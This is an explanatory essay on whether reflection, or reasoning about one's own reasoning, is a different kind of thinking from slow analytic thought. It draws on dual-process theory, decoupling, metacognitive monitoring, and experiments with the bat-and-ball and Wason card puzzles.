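# Reasoning about one's own reasoning, and how it differs from slow analytic thought

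## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Reflection, in one old sense of the word, is thinking about one's own thinking. People reflect when they ask whether a belief is well founded, where an idea came from, or whether they acted for a good reason. Slow analytic thought is wider, and covers effortful, step-by-step thinking about any subject, such as a tax bill or a chess position. Both take time, and both feel like something a person does rather than something that happens to them. Smithies notes in *Reflection On* that philosophers from Plato to the present have given reflection a central role in human rationality. Psychologists have mostly studied slow thought by contrast with fast thought. It is an open question whether reflection is a different kind of deliberate thinking or ordinary slow thinking about oneself.

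### One puzzle, three people

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs five cents. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who study human judgment, published the puzzle in 2002, and psychologists have used it heavily since. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 15*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Nick Byrd mentions a 2023 follow-up by Meyer and Frederick with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants.

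Suppose Ann hears the puzzle and immediately says "ten cents". Ben sets up the equation, solves it and says "five cents". He thinks about the prices throughout and never about his own thinking. Cara is inclined to say "ten cents" but asks herself why. She decides that $1.10 splits so easily into a dollar and ten cents that she had divided it that way before taking in the word "more". That is a bad reason for an answer, so she rejects ten cents, does the algebra and also says "five cents".

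Ben and Cara both worked to reach the same answer. The question is whether Cara's extra step was a different kind of activity from Ben's algebra.

### Fast and slow, first-order and second-order

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into two types, popularly called System 1 and System 2. Type 1 processing runs by itself once something triggers it. Type 2 processing loads working memory (the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about) and lets the person reason about suppositions. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend roughly this distinction in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, collected pairs of terms such as "automatic" and "controlled" or "heuristic" and "analytic" and compared their definitions, partly with the help of a language model. They concluded that researchers were describing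 much the same thing under different labels. That conclusion is easier to accept for the psychologists' own terms than for Kant's contrast between empirical and a priori knowledge, which the comparison also included and which has no obvious connection to speed or effort.

Ann's answer comes from Type 1 processing, and Ben's algebra is Type 2. Cara's questioning of herself also looks like Type 2, because it takes effort and she has to hold the tempting answer in mind without accepting it. So the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 separates Ann from the other two but doesn't separate Ben from Cara.

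Reasoning about one's own reasoning can be distinguished from slow analytic thought by its subject matter. First-order thought is about the world, such as Ben's thought that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When Cara thinks that ten cents only seems right because of how the number splits, she is having a second-order thought, which is a thought about her own thinking. Either kind can be fast or slow. For example, someone who hears the puzzle and instantly thinks "I always fall for these" has had a second-order thought without effort.

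Cara's thought is also a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation *as* a representation. She treats "ten cents" as an idea of hers that might be wrong, not simply as the price of a ball. Ben does something similar when he lets the ball cost x and works out what follows. He keeps this supposition separate from what he believes, which psychologists call decoupling. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* treats the ability to sustain decoupling as the key feature of Type 2 thinking. But it seems that Ben can suppose something about a ball without thinking about his supposing.

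### The loop of monitoring and control

Another pair of terms comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognitive processes into an object level and a meta-level, words they took from the mathematician David Hilbert. The object level does the task, and the meta-level contains a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level about how the task is going. Control is the flow back down, which starts, stops or changes the object-level processes.

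*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) illustrates this with a student preparing for an exam. At the object level, the student reads, connects the material with things already in memory, fills in gaps and tries to memorise. In parallel, the student keeps track of how these processes are going and regulates them, for example by sensing that one chapter has not sunk in and going back to it.

Metacognition is the general name for this monitoring and control of one's own cognition, and it is a broader category than reflection. Ben may well have some. Suppose he feels unsure about a line of his algebra and rereads it. His doubt is a form of monitoring, and rereading is a form of control. The doubt can guide him even if he doesn't represent it as a state of his mind or think "I believe this line, but I may be wrong." Researchers call this kind of metacognition procedural. Cara's kind involves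 applying concepts such as *reason* and *mistake* to herself.

### Two senses of "deliberate", and several of "reflective"

"Deliberate" can mean *done on purpose*, as in a deliberate foul, or *done by weighing considerations*, as when a jury deliberates. Thinking can be deliberate in either sense without being deliberate in the other. A person who multiplies two large numbers does so on purpose but has little to weigh. A person lying awake may find that they have been weighing a job offer for half an hour without having decided to start.

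When psychologists contrast intuitive with deliberate thought, they usually mean something like the first sense. Güss and Powell quote Kahneman's description of the controlled mode of thinking as "deliberate and slower". Philosophers more often mean the second. In *Our Rational Nature*, Kornblith (2019) describes deliberating about which seminar to teach next term while walking across campus. He thinks of a few topics, considers the points for and against each, and drops one when he remembers that a colleague taught it last term. Meanwhile, he steers around students on their phones without deliberating.

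Ben's algebra is deliberate in the first sense but hardly in the second, while Cara's treatment of ten cents is deliberate in both. Weighing considerations does not by itself amount to second-order thought. The consideration that ruled out Kornblith's seminar topic, for example, was a fact about a colleague's teaching, not about Kornblith's mind. Even so, Kornblith and the philosophers he criticises call this activity a self-conscious consideration of reasons, and Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, remarks that philosophers often use "deliberation" for what he calls reflection. So a philosopher who writes that humans deliberate may mean to include thinking like Ben's, or may mean only thinking like Cara's.

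"Reflective" is even more ambiguous. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, describes Type 2 processes as slower and reflective, which covers both Ben and Cara. For Ambardekar, reflection is second-order reasoning in which people confirm or revise their unreflective responses by considering the reasons for and against them. He finds the same usage in Kornblith, who doesn't count careful thinking alone as reflection. According to Byrd (2021), in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, the philosopher of mind Christopher Peacocke uses "reflective self-knowledge" in yet another sense, for the special awareness that people have of their own mental states as opposed to anyone else's. Engineers have their own usage. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026), which describes a text-generating system, uses "self-reflection" only for the stage where the system checks its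 draft against the evidence and acts on the result, for instance by revising the draft. This is the same loop that Nelson and Narens describe, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the model has any inner faculty.

Even when reflection means thinking about thinking, its boundary is unclear. Ambardekar, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, distinguishes two cases. In the first, a visitor to a museum of illusions sees a cat and wonders whether to trust the experience, so the visitor is reasoning about their own state of mind. In the second, a juror asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. This is reasoning about a relation between propositions, and it need not involve the juror's own beliefs. Ambardekar counts both as reflection, along with checking the steps of a proof. On his definition, Ben reflects as soon as he asks whether his second equation follows from his first.

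From here on, "reflection" on its own means reasoning about one's own beliefs, inferences or reasons. Ben's check falls just outside this definition if he is asking about two equations, but meets it if he is asking whether *he* inferred well. His written work can look identical in both cases, which is one reason the dispute about reflection is hard to settle from what people write down.

### Byrd's two-factor account

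In *A Two-Factor Explication Of 'Reflection'*, Byrd (2025) draws on philosophers, scientists and centuries of ordinary English to propose that "reflection" often refers to the conscious and deliberate reconsideration of an initial intuition. In *What Is Reflective Reasoning?*, an earlier blog post, Byrd explains that both factors come in degrees. Thinking is more conscious the more the thinker is aware of it and can put it into words. It is more deliberate the more the thinker interrupts or declines to accept the output of automatic processing. Daydreaming does not count as reflection, because in Byrd's view it is conscious but not deliberate. Slowness alone does not make thinking reflective either. Self-conscious reflection, in which thinkers think about their own minds, is only one part of reflection on this account.

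Ann does not reflect, because she accepts the first answer that comes to her. Cara clearly does, and she does so self-consciously. Whether Ben reflects depends on whether ten cents crossed his mind, which the story doesn't say. If it did, and he held it back in order to calculate, then he reconsidered an intuition and so reflected, even though he was thinking only about prices. If he went straight to the equation, he had no intuition to reconsider, and on a strict reading he did not reflect. Byrd uses the term more loosely in the blog post, asking readers to multiply 13 by 16 in their heads and calling this a classic case of reflective reasoning, though few people feel drawn to a wrong answer there. By that standard, Ben reflects either way.

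The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to a family of "reflection tests" that share its ambiguity, since a correct answer earns the same mark whether it came from Ben or from Cara. Some researchers have found that scores on the mathematical versions are indistinguishable from scores on general mathematics tests, as one would expect if many of the people who pass are like Ben. In a study that Byrd describes, people thought aloud while they solved non-mathematical versions, and the best predictor of success was whether they stopped to reconsider their first response. That is decent evidence that such tests track reflection in the two-factor sense, but it doesn't show how many of those people were thinking about their own reasoning rather than just the problem.

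### Three candidate answers

On the *same-process view*, reflection is ordinary slow thinking about one's own thinking. Cara is doing the same thing as Ben, except that her topic is briefly herself. If this is right, her self-questioning should draw on the same limited resources as his algebra, so having to remember a string of digits should hamper both. Her skill at it should depend on her general reasoning ability and on how much she knows about minds. And her diagnosis of where ten cents came from is a hypothesis, with no more built-in authority than her diagnosis of Ann. Kornblith is the best-known defender of a view of this kind. In his book *On Reflection*, as Tweedt (2015) reports in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, he argues that reflective processes do not differ in kind even from unreflective ones, since both rely heavily on System 1. That would put Cara closer to Ann as well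 as to Ben. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) describes a version for machines, in which a program stores a record of its own reasoning. To look up how it chose a method, the program uses the same operation that it uses on any other stored structure.

On the *separate-level view*, reflection is a further level added to slow thinking, with its own function. Cara's extra step settled whether an answer she already had should stand, which algebra does not do. If this view is right, we would expect the two abilities to vary separately. Ben might be excellent at algebra but very bad at telling when to distrust himself, and training or brain injury might change one ability without changing the other. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws this distinction for artificial agents. It describes deliberation as thinking out decisions, and reflection as a higher-level process that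 places the deliberating agent in a context. The Nelson and Narens loop does not by itself favour this view, since "meta-level" names a role, and the same machinery might play the meta-level and object-level roles at different moments.

The *transformative view* is that the capacity for reflection changes the character of all of a thinker's reasoning, including reasoning in which the thinker does not use it. In *Transparency and Reflection*, the philosopher Matthew Boyle argues that self-awareness "transforms the nature of our cognition in general" (quoted in *Understanding baseless self knowledge*). On this view, Ben understood what he was doing as he worked on the puzzle, so he can say straight away why he answered five cents, without investigating himself. Cara makes explicit a self-awareness that Ben already had. The important difference is then between the two of them and a creature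 that could solve the equation but could never ask whether its reasons were good. Experiments that compare adults who reflect with adults who don't would miss that difference, since every adult in the sample has the capacity to reflect.

A reader can accept parts of different answers. Cara did several things in a few seconds: she noticed a pull toward ten cents, held back from answering, worked out where the pull came from, concluded that its source was a poor reason, and refused to endorse the answer. Someone could hold that a separate mechanism did the noticing, and that she reached the conclusion about reasons by the same kind of plain inference Ben uses. A defender of the transformative view could agree that Cara's explicit self-questioning was ordinary slow thinking and still insist that Ben's algebra involved more self-awareness than it appeared to.

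## What makes slow analytic thought slow and deliberate

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing only by working memory and decoupling, and Type 1 only by its autonomy, meaning that it runs by itself. They treat the other features usually listed for each type as correlates, which often accompany that type but can be absent. Ben's algebra, for example, took time and effort and gave him the right answer. Most people would mention these features when describing slow thinking, but all three are correlates.

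### Why slowness, effort and accuracy are only correlates

Working memory holds very little at once, so people have to work through a long problem in stages. Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning*, say this is why Type 2 processes are relatively slow. Slowness therefore usually follows from the definition, though a short enough piece of Type 2 thinking can be quick. Over and Evans add that Type 2 processes deliver intermediate results to consciousness, while Type 1 processes deliver only a final product. Ben is aware of 2x = 0.10 on his way to five cents, whereas Ann is aware only of "ten cents" and perhaps of feeling sure about it.

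Effort varies within Type 2 thinking. A person can apply a rule in working memory carefully or casually, and Evans and Stanovich call this a difference of mode, not of type. Modes lie on a continuum and vary with personality and culture.

Accuracy is an even worse guide to which type of thinking someone used. People can practise a correct rule until it becomes automatic, so someone who has seen many puzzles like the bat and ball may think of five cents immediately. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found something similar with judgments that pitted statistics against stereotypes. Statistics interfered when people with high cognitive capacity tried to judge by their beliefs, whereas beliefs interfered when people with low capacity tried to judge by the statistics. Probabilities may be more intuitive than stereotypes for high-capacity reasoners, in which case some of their advantage on reasoning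 tests comes from Type 1 processes. Type 2 thinking can also go wrong, for example when people search hard for flaws only in arguments whose conclusions they dislike.

### A supposition, step by step

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that shows what decoupling does. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

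Suppose Ben is considering the 7. He can see the number and doesn't know what is on the back.

1. He supposes that there is an A on the back.
2. He combines this with what he sees. The card would then have an A and a 7, which would break the rule.
3. He doesn't conclude that the rule is false, because he has only supposed the A. He concludes that it would be false *if* the A were there.
4. He supposes that there is a K on the back instead. The rule says nothing about K, so it would survive.
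5. The two suppositions lead to different verdicts on the rule, so the back of this card matters and he decides to turn it over.

He works out in the same way that he can leave the 3 alone, because no letter on its back could break the rule. The right choice is A and 7, but only about 10% of people make it. Most choose either A alone or A and 3.

While Ben works on the 7, he has two descriptions of the same card, one in which the back is unknown and one in which it has an A. If he took the supposed A for a real one, he would think he had refuted the rule without turning the card over. Decoupling prevents this. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich traces the idea to the psychologist Alan Leslie's work on pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must not end up believing that it is one. Leslie proposed that the child copies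 the ordinary representation and manipulates the copy, which is cut off from the world.

Keeping the copy separate takes mental capacity. Stanovich conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mainly measure how well people can sustain such simulations. He also thinks decoupling evolved to be demanding because an animal absorbed in imaginary situations would lose track of the real one. This evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test.

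### Must Ben think about his own supposing?

If decoupling requires metarepresentation, then all Type 2 thinking is partly second-order, and Ben already does a little of what Cara does when she questions her own answer.

There is a reasonable case for this. Ben has to treat the supposed A differently from the 7 he sees, and he has to remember which conclusions depend on the supposition so that he can drop them when he drops it. It is hard to see how he could do that without representing the A as something he is merely supposing. Leslie himself considered the copies in pretend play to be metarepresentations. Evans and Stanovich mention metarepresentation and simulation together as things other animals largely lack, though a species can have both abilities without their being the same.

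The opposing case is that the difference lies in how Ben uses the representation, not in what it represents. Someone who wants it to rain doesn't need to think "this is only a wish" to avoid believing that it is raining. Similarly, a family might copy its budget onto a second spreadsheet and double the rent to see what would happen. The second sheet is hypothetical because nobody pays bills from it, even though no cell labels it as hypothetical. The family knows which sheet is which, but a program could keep them apart without that knowledge, by paying bills from the first and ignoring the second. Perhaps Ben's mind likewise stores suppositions where the processes that form beliefs and guide action don't access them.

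Evidence from children suggests the same. They start to pretend at around two, but most fail standard tests of false-belief understanding until they are about four. So they seem able to decouple before they understand much about what a representation is. The evidence isn't decisive, because those tests also require language and self-control, so two-year-olds may understand more than the tests show.

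The case against metarepresentation seems stronger for simple suppositions like Ben's, because his thoughts are about a card throughout. He would need metarepresentation if he started thinking about his own supposing, for instance if he wondered whether his habit of checking the obvious letters first had made him miss something. The ability to decouple may well be necessary for that kind of thought, since Cara has to consider "ten cents" without accepting it, but it isn't sufficient.

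### Starting a simulation and keeping it going

Stanovich divides Type 2 thinking into two levels of control, the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind sustains a simulation and keeps it decoupled. The reflective mind consists of a person's high-level goals and thinking dispositions, and its key function is to detect the need to interrupt autonomous processing and start a simulation.

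Woods (2012), discussing Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* in *Book Review*, reports that Stanovich classifies the usual mistake on the bat-and-ball puzzle as a failure to start the simulation. Ann can probably do the algebra, and would do it if someone told her that her first answer was wrong. If she had started but got lost in the equations, her mistake would be a failure to sustain the simulation.

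This supports the separate-level view less than it seems to, because "reflective" has a special meaning here. The dispositions that Evans and Stanovich list include collecting information before making up one's mind, looking for other points of view and thinking about future consequences. A person can do all of these without thinking about their own reasoning. Matching the strength of one's opinion to the evidence is closer to reflection proper, because it concerns one's own opinion. Woods similarly objects that noticing when one's usual way of thinking isn't working is quite different from having a generally careful style, and may be an independent sign of rationality.

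Stanovich's main evidence for the division comes from differences between people. Intelligence tests make it obvious that the test-taker should reason, so they mostly measure how well people sustain reasoning. On tests of rational thinking, people have to notice for themselves that they should reason. If noticing this need and sustaining reasoning are distinct abilities, intelligence should only partly predict performance on these tests, and dispositions should predict some of the remaining variation.

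The correlations with intelligence fit this. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich puts them at 0.45 to 0.55 for probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning and the ability to judge an argument's logic regardless of its believability. He puts them at 0.25 to 0.35 for avoiding overconfidence and for resisting the influence of wording or an arbitrary starting number. He considers myside bias, the tendency to favour one's existing opinions, entirely uncorrelated with intelligence. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variance in scores, and one of 0.3 for only 9%.

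Dispositions could explain much of what remains, though knowledge and measurement error must account for some of it too. Woods quotes Stanovich as saying there is "substantial and growing" evidence that dispositions predict performance after researchers control for intelligence, especially evidence about the tendency to strip a problem of unnecessary context. However, Woods also reports Stanovich's admission that the data on dispositions largely parallel the data on intelligence. Controlling for scores on an imperfect intelligence test also doesn't fully control for intelligence, so a disposition questionnaire may pick up some of the ability that the test missed. Even if dispositions contribute independently, that could be because some people use the same reasoning process more often, not because they have an extra process.

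Woods raises a further problem. If the reflective mind is Type 2 in the sense that people have to engage it deliberately, then something has to start the process that starts the reasoning, and something else has to start that process. The regress ends only if some interruption happens automatically. Woods suggests separating how a process begins from how it runs, so that a careful person might engage slow reasoning automatically and then carry it out with effort. Researchers have proposed that feelings of confidence or conflict are among the triggers.

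### Slow but shallow

Slow thinking isn't always deep. Stanovich uses the term *serial associative cognition* for thinking that proceeds step by step but stays within the first model of the situation that comes to mind. He counts it as a form of mental miserliness, alongside relying on Type 1 processing and failing to override it.

For example, a man might spend an evening deciding whether to accept a job. He pictures the office, then the commute, then the salary, then what he could buy with it. Each thought leads to the next, and his thinking is slow and conscious. But he never imagines staying where he is or asking for more money, so after hours of thought he has considered only one possibility and has nothing to compare it with.

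According to Stanovich, some people get Wason's puzzle wrong because they assume the rule is true and look for cards that would fit it. They choose A and 3 without considering that the 7 could have an A on its back. A variant of the puzzle counts against this explanation. If the rule says that a card with an A does *not* have a 3 on the other side, someone who assumed the rule was true would choose A and 7. Over and Evans report that people still mostly choose A and 3, which is now the right answer, so they seem to choose the cards that the rule mentions.

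Serial associative cognition might still be common elsewhere, and reflection isn't obviously the remedy. The man with the job offer could broaden his thinking by asking himself "Am I thinking about this too narrowly?", which is a thought about his own thinking. But he could also do it by asking "What else could I do?", which is only a thought about his options.

### Whether the steps happen on purpose

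In *Mental ballistics*, Galen Strawson (2003) argues that much less of our thinking is action than we suppose. Seli (2017) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*. According to Strawson, concentrating on a problem, keeping attention on it and bringing a wandering mind back are all actions. But then the person has to wait for something to come to mind, and nobody intentionally controls what comes. So judging, deciding and having an idea are not actions, even when they result from an effort to think. Strawson describes reaching a decision as "really just reflex", though of a distinctively rational kind (quoted in Wu, *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*).

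Seli illustrates this with the example of dividing 1,216 by 8. A person wants the answer and makes an effort to find it. Dividing 12 by 8 comes to mind, then 1 with a remainder of 4, and eventually 152. The person doesn't choose the answer 152, just as Ben doesn't choose the answer five cents.

A reviewer of the essay collection *Mental Actions* observes that someone can set a definite aim for a bodily action before carrying it out. This doesn't seem possible with thinking, because anyone who has fully specified the thought they intend to have has already had it.

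Seli replies that Strawson's standard for control is too strict. If control required knowing the exact outcome beforehand, nobody could control a calculation, because a person who already knew the answer was 152 would not need to divide. Strawson might instead mean that we bring about the answer only indirectly, by starting a process that produces it. But Seli argues that we lack direct control even over the mental events that Strawson accepts as actions, so directness can't be the test.

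Strawson also argues from experience, saying that his own thinking feels passive. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have influenced this feeling. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time, and researchers use this effect as an indirect sign of feeling in control. In one experiment Seli cites, the effect was weaker in people who had read essays against free will. That makes Seli's suspicion possible, but the experiment concerned bodily actions, and it doesn't show that Strawson's own experience is mistaken.

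Both sides can agree about most of what happens when someone does long division. The person picks a method, notices a remainder, rechecks a doubtful step and stops when the answer is complete. Strawson would describe this as repeatedly setting the stage, and Seli as controlling the calculation. Someone walking to a shop doesn't choose each muscle contraction, but we still say they walk there on purpose. It seems fair to say that Ben does his algebra on purpose too, as long as we don't take this to mean that he selects each thought before having it.

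Strawson's point applies to Cara as much as to Ben. She can choose to ask herself why ten cents appealed to her, but she then has to wait for an explanation to occur to her. If reflection is deliberate in some way that algebra isn't, the reason isn't greater control over which thoughts arrive.

### Reaching conclusions or defending them

So far, Type 2 thinking has been what produces an answer, but the earliest version of dual-process theory in the psychology of reasoning gave it a lesser role. Over and Evans write that the theory began with two conflicting findings about the card puzzle. People's choices suggested that they were just picking the cards named in the rule, but when experimenters asked them to explain their choices, they talked sensibly about proving the rule true or false.

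In 1975 Wason and Evans gave the same people both versions of the rule and asked them to justify each choice in writing. On the version with "not", people generally said they chose A and 3 to prove the rule false, which is sound logic. On the ordinary version, the same people chose the corresponding cards but said they wanted to prove the rule true, even when they had done the version with "not" first. Someone who understood the logic would be unlikely to lose that understanding a minute later because the rule no longer contained "not". Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious Type 1 process had picked the cards and that Type 2 reasoning had then supplied a justification. In a follow-up study they told people that a particular set of cards was the solution, and people confidently justified whichever commonly chosen set they were given. Lucas and Ball replicated the essential results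 of the 1975 experiment in 2005.

In later versions of the theory, Type 2 thinking competes with intuition and can overrule it to reach the right answer. Over and Evans point out that in 2019 Evans discussed how to reconcile this view with the earlier one. He proposed that people usually reason in support of their first intuition but sometimes intervene to replace it. Pennycook, another dual-process theorist, similarly treats rationalisation and decoupling as two forms of Type 2 processing.

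The combined account is more believable than the claim that slow thinking is only ever rationalisation. Hardly anyone has an intuition that 1,216 divided by 8 is 152, so someone who works it out is rarely defending an answer they already had. Rationalisation is a greater danger when an answer is already attractive and a plausible argument for it is easy to find. Both conditions are usually met when people ask themselves "Why did I choose that?" The people in Wason and Evans's experiments were reflecting, in the sense used here, because they were thinking about their own reasons, and they seem to have got those reasons wrong.

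### If there is only one system

Several critics deny that there are two types of processing. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. They also pointed out that six independent two-way contrasts, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, would allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If each contrast perfectly predicted the others, only two combinations would occur, but clearly more than two do.

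Evans and Stanovich reply that their theory needs only one contrast that always holds, and that two different mechanisms can both follow rules. Mugg (2015) objects in *How Many Minds Do We Need?* that a dual-process theory defined so thinly either loses its explanatory power or has to bring back the longer list of features. He proposes a single reasoning system that works like a mixing board, with a separate switch or slider for each feature. The same system can be conscious and automatic on one occasion, and unconscious and controlled on another.

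The best evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments that interfere with one of them. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. When the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, 71% accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which does not follow. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same invalid form with an unbelievable conclusion, that some millionaires are not rich. Later studies found that people relied more on believability and less on logic when they were under time pressure or had to remember something else while reasoning. If these burdens only made the task harder, one might have expected more random guessing.

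That is good evidence that some ways of answering depend on working memory much more than others, but weaker evidence for a sharp boundary. A one-system theorist can say that people fall back on a simpler rule when they don't have enough working memory for a more demanding one. Evans and Stanovich reject this reply, partly because brain imaging shows activity in different regions when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. But a single system might also use different regions at different settings. Mugg says that his theory would be false if two simultaneous reasoning processes gave a person contradictory beliefs. Evans and Stanovich don't think that dual processes require such beliefs, so failing to find them wouldn't refute their theory.

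If the critics are right, defenders of the same-process view can no longer describe reflection as Type 2 processing about oneself. They would have to describe it as ordinary reasoning about oneself, as slow, conscious and controlled as the occasion demands. Defenders of the separate-level view could no longer place reflection on top of a distinct Type 2 system, although they could still cite evidence that some people reason well but are bad at noticing when they need to. Even if Ben's and Cara's thinking were equally slow, conscious and controlled, Cara would still be asking whether she had a good reason for her answer, while Ben was asking what a ball costs.

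## How thinking is monitored and controlled without being thought about

Ben rereads a line of algebra when he feels unsure of it, and he stops when he feels sure enough. Feelings like these seem to start, prolong and end much of our slow thinking. They may solve the problem Woods raised of how slow thinking could start itself.

### One puzzle from start to finish

Some puzzles ask for a word that makes a compound or a familiar phrase with each of three others, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*. People often think first of a word that fits only one or two of the three. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson offer a framework for what happens next, which extends the loop of monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens described for memory.

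Suppose Ben tries the puzzle. As he reads the words, he gets a quick impression of whether he can solve it, which Ackerman and Thompson call an initial judgment of solvability. If the puzzle looked hopeless, he might skip it. "Pinecone" comes to mind first, with a *feeling of rightness*, the degree to which a first answer feels right. The feeling is weak because "crabcone" isn't a word, so he keeps looking. He tries "cake", which goes with crab but not with pine. He has some *intermediate confidence* in each candidate. Then he thinks of "apple", which gives pineapple, crab apple and apple sauce. His confidence jumps and he writes it down. If he had found nothing better than "cake", he would eventually have given up, or handed in "cake" without much hope.

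Ben thinks about words throughout. Ackerman and Thompson compare this kind of monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and turns the furnace on or off. In a book chapter, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) point out that the usual definition of metacognition, "thinking about thinking", suggests introspection, whereas most theorists mean something more like the thermostat.

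### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that fast thinking produces both an answer and a feeling of how right it is, and that this feeling influences how much more people think about the answer. She and her colleagues tested this with a two-response method. People give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. Then they reconsider the problem for as long as they want and give a final answer. When the feeling is strong, people spend less time rethinking and rarely change their answers. Ackerman and Thompson report the same relationship across many tasks, from simple to complex.

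That correlation doesn't prove that the feeling causes the rethinking, since a hard problem might produce both. But the feeling responds to things that have little to do with difficulty. People feel surer when an answer comes quickly or the content is familiar, whether or not they are right. Given the premises "All of the chemists are artists" and "Some of the artists are beekeepers", many people would accept "Some of the beekeepers are chemists", although the beekeepers might all be artists who aren't chemists. One theory is that people use a shortcut, giving the conclusion the less informative of the two quantifiers, in this case "some". Thompson and colleagues found that when a conclusion fitted the shortcut, people judged it faster, felt surer about it and reconsidered it less, whether or not it followed from the premises.

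This monitoring can be badly calibrated. *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025) describes studies by Mata in which people were about as confident in their wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball as in their right answers to general knowledge questions. But they were more confident when they got the bat-and-ball problems right, so their confidence carried some information. Ann may therefore have been monitoring herself in the usual way when she quickly answered "ten cents", and got a misleadingly strong feeling of rightness.

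Ball and Richardson also describe Białek's hypothesis that poorer monitoring sometimes helps reasoning. People occasionally reason better in a foreign language, and Białek suggests this is because they are less sensitive to the feelings that normally make a first answer seem right, so they reconsider problems they would otherwise answer immediately. The evidence for this hypothesis is still limited.

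### Why people stop

People tend to be less confident in slow answers than in quick ones. This suggests that they don't simply keep thinking until their confidence reaches a fixed target, say 80%. If they did, their final confidence would be around 80% however long they took, and anyone who couldn't reach the target would never stop thinking.

Rakefet Ackerman's explanation is that the target falls as time passes. In the first experiment in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013), 44 students solved word puzzles like Ben's, rating their confidence after three seconds and then every fifteen seconds until they answered. Half also had a "don't know" button. Confidence rose as students worked on a puzzle, but their final confidence was lowest on the puzzles that took longest. One group kept working on moderately quick puzzles when their early confidence averaged 33%,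 yet submitted their slowest answers at that same average.

Students submitted slow answers with low confidence even when they could press a "don't know" button, so being required to answer can't be the only reason people submit weak answers. Of the 22 students with the button, 19 used it, after 57 seconds on average. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 40 people and twelve misleading problems, including the bat and ball. People probably lose some confidence because they take slowness as a sign that a problem is hard, but that doesn't explain why people with a fixed standard would submit the answer instead of pressing the button.

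In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) reports three experiments, with 596 participants, on how people give up. The confidence level at which participants gave up didn't depend on how long they had been thinking, and it stayed about the same across different incentives, tasks and labels for the option ("don't know", "skip" or "help"). Ackerman's current model therefore has three stopping rules. The confidence people require to submit an answer falls over time, a separate confidence threshold governs giving up, and people limit how long they will spend.

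In earlier work that Ackerman reviews, participants gave up by choosing "don't know" in only 7% of their responses to misleading mathematical and logical problems, even though they got only about 35% right. We would expect this if confidence controls whether people give up, because misleading problems leave people confident when they are wrong.

### How slow thinking could switch itself on

On the traditional account, slow thinking checks the fast answer and intervenes if it disagrees. But to find a disagreement, it must already have worked out its own answer, so it would have to be running before it could decide to start. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the usual repairs fail:

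- Perhaps an easy, partial form of slow thinking does the checking. If it can find the slow answer, nobody needs the demanding form. If it can't, it has nothing to compare the fast answer with.
- Perhaps a third system compares the two answers. It would still have to wait for the slow one.
- Perhaps both kinds of thinking always run together. That wastes effort whenever they agree, and the fast answer has to wait until the slow one arrives.

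De Neys proposes that fast thinking itself triggers the switch to slow thought. It can do this because it often produces the logical answer as well as the tempting one. "Five cents" might occur to someone intuitively alongside "ten cents", and the conflict between them would then prompt deliberation. This account rejects what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can reach the logical answer on problems like this.

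The main evidence comes from stricter two-response experiments, in which people must give their first answer against a deadline, while remembering something else, or both. Bago and De Neys ran four of them in *Fast logic?*, and *The Smart System 1* (2019) presents seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. According to De Neys, people who finish with the right answer more often started with it than with a wrong one, which is not what we would expect if deliberation normally corrected a bad intuition. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which restricting people's ability to deliberate lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%. Even people who give the tempting wrong answer tend to be slower and less confident than on matched problems without a conflict, which suggests they have some inkling of the alternative.

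De Neys admits that a deadline can't guarantee that nobody deliberated. It also isn't clear that the intuitions are really logical. People who gave the right answer straight away often struggled to justify it, and justifications were better after deliberation. Ball and Richardson describe experiments on a problem about a man from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, whose description makes him sound like an engineer. Normally the numbers make it more likely that he is a lawyer. In a modified version, the interviewers had picked two lawyers and two engineers, so the original numbers were irrelevant. People's response times and confidence still showed signs of a conflict between those numbers and the description. Some apparent logical intuitions may therefore just be a habit of paying attention to proportions.

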